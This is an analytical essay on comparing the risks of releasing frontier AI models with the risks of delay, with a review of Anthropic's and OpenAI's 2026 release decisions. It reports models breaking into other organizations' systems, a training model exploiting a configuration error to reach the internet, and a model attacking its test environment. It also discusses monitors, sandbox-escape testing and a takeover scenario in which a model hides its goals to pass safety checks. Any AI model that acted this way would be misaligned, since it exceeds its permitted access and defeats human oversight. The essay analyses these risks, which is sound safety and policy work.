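Relaxing the safeguards doesn't change the number of attackers who get help if all of them can already get it elsewhere. If only 60 can, the number rises by a quarter. In the last row, the company remains more protective than its rival, but the number rises by more than a third because each attacker now has two reasonable chances of getting help instead of one. This assumes that the two sets of safeguards fail independently. If the same people could get past both, the number would stay at 50.

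The table also leaves out any extra ability that attackers might gain from using both models. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can combine models with different strengths to do more harm than they could with any one model.

For harms other than misuse, total risk is even less likely to stay the same. If a chatbot sometimes worsens a user's mental illness, more people will be harmed when a second company relaxes its safeguards, because more people will be using risky models. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent, and escaped models might also help each other.

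Errors in the checks also add up. If a company got each of the three checks right 80 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. Its errors may also be systematic. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could make this worse.

### Baselines with and without current AI

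The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose a group of attackers has a 2 percent chance of success without AI, 9 percent with existing models and 10 percent with a new one. The new model adds 8 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 1 point compared with existing models.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The 1 point is the immediate effect of this release, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to go ahead. A government deciding whether to regulate the industry needs the 8-point figure, which is the combined effect of AI on this danger. A company that reports only the smaller figure leaves out most of the risk that AI has created, including any from its own earlier models.

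The 1-point figure also depends on the other models staying as dangerous as they are now. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open model is a fairly stable baseline. But a company with a closed model can repair its safeguards within days or withdraw the model. If it takes either step after a competitor has relaxed safeguards, the competitor's model becomes the easier one to misuse. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to let companies consider comparisons with open models when deciding how to protect their weights, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

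The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the two approaches. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all six companies in Williams and colleagues' list. According to the paper, a baseline fixed at, say, 2023 is clear and consistent but could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the danger that have nothing to do with AI. A baseline that moves with the industry avoids both problems but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

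Companies can use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with competitors. In 2025, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline to measure how dangerous a model was without safeguards, but took competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require. Its current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons still includes, as an example baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023. Version 3.4 of its policy also commits the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This makes gradual increases in risk easier to notice, but does not limit the risk.

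The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. That would stop a developer from undercutting the rest, but it would not restore the standard if an uncooperative developer had already lowered it.

### How small increases accumulate

Suppose the risk of serious harm starts at 1 percent a year and each new release raises the latest baseline by 10 percent. Every developer can truthfully say that its model raises the existing risk by only 10 percent.

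| Release | Increase over the latest baseline | Yearly risk after release | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.33% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.61% | 0.15 |
| 7 | 10% | 1.95% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.59% | 0.24 |

After ten releases that each raise the risk by 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times the original. The tenth release adds more than twice as many percentage points as the first. A developer that limits its added risk to a fixed percentage of the latest baseline can therefore add more risk as the world becomes more dangerous.

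Each release also raises the baseline that the next developer cites. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and two companies take turns releasing models, each raising the current risk by a tenth. After ten releases, the company that went first has added 0.76 of the 1.59 new percentage points, but at each later release it counted its own earlier additions as existing risk. This can happen without either company lying or miscalculating.

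A company can also start such a sequence without relaxing any safeguard its framework requires. Williams and colleagues note that Meta's 2025 framework considered benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which might have led Meta to accept lighter safeguards. Competitors that compared themselves with Meta's models could then have lowered their own safeguards.

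They call this slow accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic, and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless release prompts many companies to relax their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race. The promise stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but both can still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

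A fixed baseline would stop the accumulation earlier. If regulators allowed at most a 25 percent increase over the original risk, the third release in the table would exceed the limit. Ten releases would fit under that limit only if each added no more than about 2.3 percent. However, a company cannot decide alone who gets to use the allowance.

Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say the worker would have become ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Courts might apply the same reasoning to an AI company, especially if it had recognized a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

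### Racing when everyone shares the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much self-interest would slow a company that would lose everything in a catastrophe. Gan considers three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three, but a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

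Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month that reduced cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company that slows down alone bears the full cost of its delay but removes only its own third of the hazard. It therefore requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. It also loses ground in the race for the prize, which adds another 7.5 points:

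reduction required = number of companies × cost of a month's delay + loss from falling behind

The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what the companies would require under a common rule. The next table shows results in Gan's main scenario, which starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed.

| Who slows down | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
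|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three companies | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% at one, 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at all three | 6% |

One company's restraint reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule does. Its rivals slow down in response, but by much less. By Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 61 percent if they did not respond, so most of the reduction comes from removing that company's own contribution.

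These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He assumes that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. It also counts only the companies' own profits and losses, so even the common rule is the one that is best for them and may not be best for the public. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent, and a racing company would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 1.7 percentage points.

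The risk in the main scenario rises from 53 percent with two companies to 81 percent with four, because each company has more rivals to lose the prize to. Gan also finds that publishing every discovery immediately would slow companies to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. But Gan's model covers only catastrophes caused by a loss of control over AI. It leaves out misuse, and publishing the weights of an AI system that can help attackers would also remove its safeguards.

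Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary agreement to adopt internal controls and independent audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. If all three companies in his model increased the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

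### When safer methods bring deployment forward

Binder pointed out that safer methods can tempt developers to deploy earlier. Suppose the deployment risk is 40 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the baseline hazard is 1 percent a year. Under his rule, the developer should wait about 15 years, until the risk reaches the threshold of 9 percent. If a discovery immediately halves the risk to 20 percent, the developer should wait only about 8 years, and the risk at launch is still 9 percent.

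A developer that counts everyone's risks is right to launch earlier. The discovery then raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 78 to 84 percent, because people spend seven fewer years exposed to the other danger. If the developer kept to the original date, the discovery would raise the chance only to 82 percent. A developer that launches early for profit may lose some of this gain by launching sooner than the danger of waiting justifies.

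Gan measures this effect in a model of a race. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept the same pace, the full-speed risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would respond by spending more on capability research, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the higher productivities he tests, companies lose between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement by racing faster. Better safety methods still help in his model, but forecasts that leave out the companies' response overstate the benefit.

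The same can happen when companies tie their safeguards to competitors'. If a company develops a cheaper and more effective filter, it may release a more capable model behind it. Competitors that compare only capabilities may then cite that release to justify deploying similar models with worse filters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies guard against this by also requiring a comparison of safeguards, but this works only if the comparison is accurate.

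### When a lone pause would make things worse

The companies' best reply to these criticisms is that a careful developer that stops alone gives up influence to careless ones. The weaker version of this reply is that a lone pause achieves little. Gan's results partly support it, since one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but that is still a reduction of 18 percentage points. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could increase total risk.

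A company's pause increases total risk only if it adds more risk from competitors than it removes. Suppose a careful company's development adds 1 percentage point of risk a year and a careless competitor's adds 3. If the careful company pauses and the competitor's contribution stays the same, the total falls from 4 points to 3. The total rises only if the competitor's contribution grows to more than 4 points, an increase of more than a third. If both companies were equally careful and added 2 points each, the competitor's contribution would have to more than double.

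A competitor could become more dangerous in several ways. The careful company's customers might switch to the riskier model. Competitors might lose access to safety research that the careful company would have shared, or no longer feel pressure to match its safeguards. Governments might pay less attention to the careful company once it no longer had a leading model. Competitors might also speed up. In Gan's model, they do so in response to a small slowdown if the prize for leading is small relative to what each company would earn anyway. But every company in the model puts the same share of its computing power into safety, so the model cannot show what happens when a more careful one drops out.

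The reply is weakest when the careful company has a clear lead, because it can then pause until competitors have nearly caught up without letting them take the lead. Anthropic accepts this, since its commitment to delay applies when no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The reply is also weak if the company can keep doing safety research during the pause, or if competitors have said they would pause too and the company can verify whether they do.

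Even where the reply holds, it justifies continuing to develop AI, not relaxing safeguards on the models a company releases. A company can stay at the frontier with its filters on, unless they cost so much or drive away so many customers that it can no longer compete. Strict safeguards can also attract customers, as Williams and colleagues point out, and protect a company's reputation if a competitor's model causes a disaster.

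## How developers decided in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made four decisions in 2026 about models they considered too dangerous for ordinary release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, then released it with its strongest hacking functions restricted. It later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late November, Anthropic postponed the general release of new advanced models. Except with Mythos Preview, the companies said much more about the danger of release than about the danger of waiting.

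### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project. In April it gave the model to about 50 organizations. A general release could let attackers exploit unpatched software, but waiting could let rivals catch up, which Anthropic later expected to happen within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic published counts of the flaws the model had found, but did not publish an estimate of how likely a general release was to lead to a serious attack.

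OpenAI saw the same danger in waiting. In an April action plan, it predicted that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. But it chose much wider access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that its program for defenders would open to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. The two companies' models were not equally dangerous, since Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Still, the programs show that limited release can mean anything from a few dozen organizations to thousands of people.

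An open-weight model first completed the same attack in July, so the organizations with access had a head start of about three months by at least one measure. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the decision to defend the company's strategy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

### How limited release changes the comparison

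Limited release can work well for software flaws because a few organizations maintain the programs that most of the world uses. When they fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so giving them the model may provide much of the protection that a general release would. Vetting also reduces the risk of misuse by keeping most attackers from getting access.

A developer with this option should compare general release, limited release and holding the model back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general release carries a one-time risk of 4 percent and removes half of the baseline hazard, while limited release carries a risk of 0.5 percent and removes 40 percent. The table gives the total chance of serious harm over a year.

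| Baseline hazard | No release | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 11.4% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| 2% a month | 21.5% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| 4% a month | 38.7% | 25.7% | 24.7% |

General release is safer than no release once the hazard passes about 0.7 percent a month, but safer than limited release only above about 2.9 percent. At 1 percent a month, limited release is therefore the safest of the three. A developer that overlooked limited release would choose general release once the hazard passed about 0.7 percent, less than a quarter of the level that would justify it.

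The example also shows how a growing danger can eventually justify wider access. Organizations outside a limited release still need protection, and they lose more by waiting as the danger grows. If attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere, a general release also adds less to what they can already do.

Vetting customers does much less to prevent harm from the model's own behavior than to prevent misuse, because a model can exceed its instructions even while working for a trusted customer. Limited release still helps somewhat, since the model runs fewer tasks and the developer can watch them more closely, but the difference in risk between limited and general release is probably smaller than it is for misuse.

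### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work with the model wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place. It addresses the danger of waiting in one sentence, which says OpenAI believes such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

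Developers had reasons for caution beyond Astra's test results. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most of these break-ins happened during security tests. The break-ins gave developers reason to raise their estimates of how often a capable model would exceed its instructions, which is part of deployment risk. Delaying release would not remove the danger of models exceeding their instructions during training and testing.

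OpenAI slowed development as well as release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. The new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if the system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

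These costs fall on OpenAI, and they count as a risk of delay in this comparison only if they leave other people less safe.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training and built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

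OpenAI judged that its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as its framework requires. The published evidence consisted of test results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

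The share of dangerous requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. Other filters and account monitoring should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. But the two percentages come from different models, and OpenAI published no matching figures for Astra from early August, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the delay.

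When OpenAI released Astra that month, it gave the public a restricted version and let a small group of testers use the advanced security functions, with plans to add more defenders later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere at first with legitimate work, including defensive security work. It therefore gave up some defensive work to reduce the risk of misuse, which is reasonable if most of the valuable repairs come from the defenders who do get access.

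A week later, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the danger of waiting more fully in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He writes that powerful capabilities will not remain with a few companies and that models from around the world, including open ones, will get closer to the leading models. He borrows the term "defenders window" from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for the period in which advanced AI can strengthen critical systems before strong attack tools become widespread. Lehane does not estimate how long the window will last or how much of the danger OpenAI's models would remove. He also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, which limits how dangerous a release can be, however dangerous it is to wait.

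In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. As with Astra, OpenAI gave defenders hacking functions that the public did not get.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Jain gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved or how much it would have to improve.

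Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet, citing its respect for restrictions. The next version fell short on a closely related quality. Safety gains in one model evidently do not fully carry over to the next, so a developer may be wrong to expect deployment risk to keep falling while it works on more capable versions.

The danger of waiting was probably small. Customers, including defenders, could already use GPT-6 Astra, so a delay deprived them only of the new version's improvements. The main concern was the model's own behavior, which restricting access to trusted users would not have fixed. Both facts made the case for holding the model back stronger than it had been for Mythos Preview.

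OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models the week before. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account, explains that on September 20 a model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The halt in training and evaluation lasted 11 days. In November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. AISI has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

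### Pacing instead of stopping

While OpenAI was making these decisions, the heads of both companies began arguing for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had been premature because models at the time could not act as coherent agents. He compared studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

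He changed his mind because AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, had started to help build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of development, and that the United States try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

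Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that he said pacing did not mean stopping, and that slower progress would be worth it. He named two ways AI could go badly. Humanity could lose control of its future to AI, or one person, company or country could gain too much power through it. The second danger complicates any decision to withhold a model, because the company keeps its own access to the model.

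OpenAI described its practice on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with different protections at each stage. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environments. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases.

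Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to make waiting less dangerous. *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on common limits that none would cross until researchers reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. If such an agreement held, a company that stopped at the limit wouldn't have to fear that rivals would go beyond it. The baseline hazard would then grow more slowly, and each company could justify waiting longer.

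Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but did not say what the first limit should be. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. These weaknesses are serious because they could leave each company unsure whether its rivals had kept the agreement, and so restore much of the pressure to go ahead.

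### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by six weeks and would also delay releasing models it already had. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the release delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes it more narrowly, as a delay in the general release of some frontier models until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard.

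Anthropic identified misuse as the danger of release, but it delayed training to make the models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. The company was moving over 100 more employees into safety and security work, and it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution and denied that an incident had prompted it.

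The clearest drawback of waiting that he described was losing ground to rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his view that six weeks is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If rivals kept advancing at the same speed, a six-week wait would use up about 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead. The press reports give no estimate of how much safer the models would be in January, when Anthropic planned to review its progress.

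Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, as rolling dice would. He thinks developers can make the risks very small through careful training and strong safeguards, and that the same AI systems will be among the best defenses against carelessly built or misused AI. In Binder's terms, work reduces deployment risk, and deployment removes part of the hazard. Both claims matter, but without numbers they could support almost any release date.

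He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. These are reasons against abandoning development, but they have little bearing on whether the company should release a particular model to the public in December or in March. The company can delay general release by a few months and still develop AI and help selected defenders.

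The essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's role in improving itself, and control over the pace of development. One proposed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety work.

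Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement and closed almost 16 percent higher. This is only weak evidence that pausing costs a developer little money, because traders may also have been reacting to weekend rumors of a code-breaking breakthrough, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

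Safety researchers were harder to satisfy. Nolan writes that several prominent ones had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Amodei's essay defends a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads its competitors to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also leads competitors to race toward superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He points out that Amodei admits a company can still set an example from second place. That would remove part of the danger Amodei sees in falling behind, though Amodei maintains that the example works better from the front.

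Within hours, OpenAI made proposals of its own. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman want common standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as confidence in safety methods grows. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level of capability. OpenAI said that it had paused training without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

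### The gap between internal and public models

The AI Futures Project author thinks that decisions to withhold a model from the public, like the one on Mythos, may increase risk. The company usually continues to use the model internally, including for AI research, and the gap between its models and those available to outsiders then steadily widens. The author worries that this gap makes the worst outcomes more likely.

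The author is mainly concerned with an AI takeover, either by a system pursuing its own goals or by one serving a small group. In a simplified scenario, a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor to the public. The successor may not attempt a takeover until after its release, but the internal model has already shaped its goals, so a safety check just before release may come too late. A sufficiently capable successor might pass the check by hiding its goals, or outmaneuver the people trying to block its release. Competitive pressure would also push the company to release such a useful system.

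In the author's view, delaying public release therefore does little about the stage that matters most. It also gives society less time to understand and respond to each advance, concentrates power in the few companies with access, and leaves outside researchers to do safety work with weaker models. The author thinks limited release to outside partners would leave most of these problems in place, and tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

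The author takes several objections seriously and thinks the most important is plausibly that public models speed up AI research elsewhere. Competitors can use the models to automate their work, or train their own models on the answers. This shortens the time available for safety work and reduces the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh these harms, and notes that a company could try to block the use of its public models for advanced AI research.

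Misuse is another objection. The author accepts that delay probably lowers the short-term risk once a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The effect over one to five years is less clear, since society learns about the dangers from repeated public releases, which also equip more defenders. Keeping public models well behind internal ones indefinitely might even be best, so that defenders always have the better tools. But that would be expensive and require unusual discipline, and society would be unprepared if the public suddenly gained access to much more capable models.

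Delaying public release may also make it politically easier to delay internal use later. Internal use may help a company learn whether a model is safe, though the author would prefer companies to learn this by using the model for less sensitive work than AI research.

Much of the disagreement with Anthropic over Mythos comes from counting different harms. The author believed the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training. A general release could still have led to serious attacks on hospitals or power companies, and a limited release was better suited to preventing them. Anthropic's decision could therefore have reduced the risk of such attacks while slightly increasing the risk of an AI takeover. Judging whether it was right overall requires estimating how much it changed each risk and how bad each outcome would be.

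The summer's incidents support the author's premise that models can be dangerous before release, but they don't show that earlier public release would have made the companies' internal work safer. That part of the argument depends on outsiders noticing problems and persuading companies or governments to act, which they might fail to do.

Anthropic's November plan partly meets the author's condition, because the company delayed training as well as general release. The plan also restricts the use of new models to build their successors, but only for 14 days, and smaller-scale research continues. For models close to automating AI research, the author would go further and have companies release each one to the public before using it for their own AI research. Because general releases are on hold, Anthropic's 14-day restriction could end before the public has access to the model. WPXI reports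 that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a delay of the same length now leaves the public further behind.

### The missing comparison

No developer appears to have published a full comparison of the risk of delay with the risk of deployment. To do so, a developer would have to estimate all the quantities in Binder's rule for the same kind of harm, and repeat the estimates for limited release. The table shows the closest published evidence for each decision.

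| Decision | Deployment risk | Hazard while waiting | Share removed by release | Safety gained by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tests of hacking ability | Rivals comparable in 6–12 months | Number of flaws found | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating, refusal rates | A "defenders window" of unstated length | No figure | Comparison with an older model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Below OpenAI's bar | No figure | No figure | No figure |
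| Anthropic's November pause | Safeguards against misuse below the desired standard | Leads of a few months, or 6–12 months over Chinese models | No figure | Progress review in January |

Anthropic came closest with Mythos Preview, because it gave a date by which the protection would lose much of its value and later reported what defenders had achieved. However, it counted flaws found rather than attacks prevented. OpenAI published the most about its safeguards, but its test for releasing Astra was whether the remaining risk was low enough, and a company can apply that test without considering the danger of waiting.

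The choices may still have been sound. A developer doesn't need precise numbers to prefer limited release when it provides most of the protection at a small fraction of the risk. Numbers matter more for the next decision, when to extend access to everyone, because the difference between limited and general release can be small, and which is better can change as the hazard grows.

Outside experts have begun to examine some of the evidence. OpenAI announced in November that four organizations would assess its work from inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors have much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. They cannot read internal messages, and only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it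 expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

The four firms in OpenAI's safety agreement will study how safe its models are, but none has the task of estimating what the public loses while a model stays unreleased. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

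## Whether the comparison can be trusted

A developer that published a full comparison of deploying with waiting would have to rely on rough guesses. In year 4 of the worked example, the hazard is 2 percent a year, deployment risk falls at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the highest acceptable deployment risk is about 6 percent. Suppose the real hazard could be ten times higher or lower, and the real rate at which deployment risk falls could be three times higher or lower. The table shows the highest acceptable deployment risk in each case.

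| Yearly hazard | Safety gain of 0.1 a year | Safety gain of 0.3 a year | Safety gain of 0.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 18.2% |

The threshold could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 67 percent. Both estimates would have to be badly wrong at once to reach either extreme, but accounting for how unlikely that is narrows the range only modestly. If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and stay within the stated ranges 90 percent of the time, there is a 90 percent chance that the threshold is between about 0.5 and 46 percent. Errors this large are plausible, since forecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ more than sixfold and guesses about the productivity of safety research differ even more.

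A range this wide can still settle a decision if the deployment risk lies well outside it. A developer confident that its risk is below 0.1 percent should deploy, and one whose risk is 80 percent should wait. A developer whose risk is 6 percent cannot use the rule to decide. Developers also have to allow for error in their estimates of deployment risk. If an estimate of 0.1 percent could be three times too low, the true risk could be as high as 0.3 percent, which falls within the bottom of the range.

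For people in their sixties, the benefits of the AstraZeneca vaccine were about 70 times its harms even at the lowest infection rate, so a tenfold error would not have changed British regulators' advice. Similarly, an AI developer that knows deployment would add to the danger does not need a precise estimate of the hazard.

### Errors in the model

Varying the inputs does not test the formula. Suppose some flaws in the worked example survive any amount of safety work, so only the part of the deployment risk above 5 percent can fall. The crossover then comes after about three and a half years, at a deployment risk of about 10 percent instead of 6. A developer that varied the hazard and the rate of safety gain but kept the original formula would not discover this.

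Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such errors matter most when the estimated probability is tiny. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may be flawed:

probability of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

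Real arguments probably fail more often than 1 time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Experts make mistakes even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

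The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on a flawed safety argument for five years while it was running. Physicists had reasoned that similar collisions happen constantly in nature without destroying planets or stars. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The corrected calculation still gave a very low risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that a physicist at a conference on global catastrophes spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

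AI safety cases can have the same weakness. If a conclusion depends on eight claims, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is about 15 percent. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent if all eight claims are true, as stated in the safety case, and 5 percent if any are false. The overall risk is then about 0.8 percent, eight times the stated figure.

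The correction matters much less when the estimate is high. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10 percent risk that becomes 10.001 percent. This problem is therefore less serious for a developer that estimates its deployment risk at 6 percent, unless the risk would be far higher if the developer's argument failed.

Model error can also strengthen the case for deploying, because the estimate of the baseline hazard may be too low. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.01 percent a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong and the hazard is 0.5 percent. The expected hazard is then about 0.06 percent a year, six times the original estimate.

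Ord and colleagues address the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The risks of releasing and delaying a dangerous AI model do not cancel as neatly, because people can describe plausible ways for either to cause harm.

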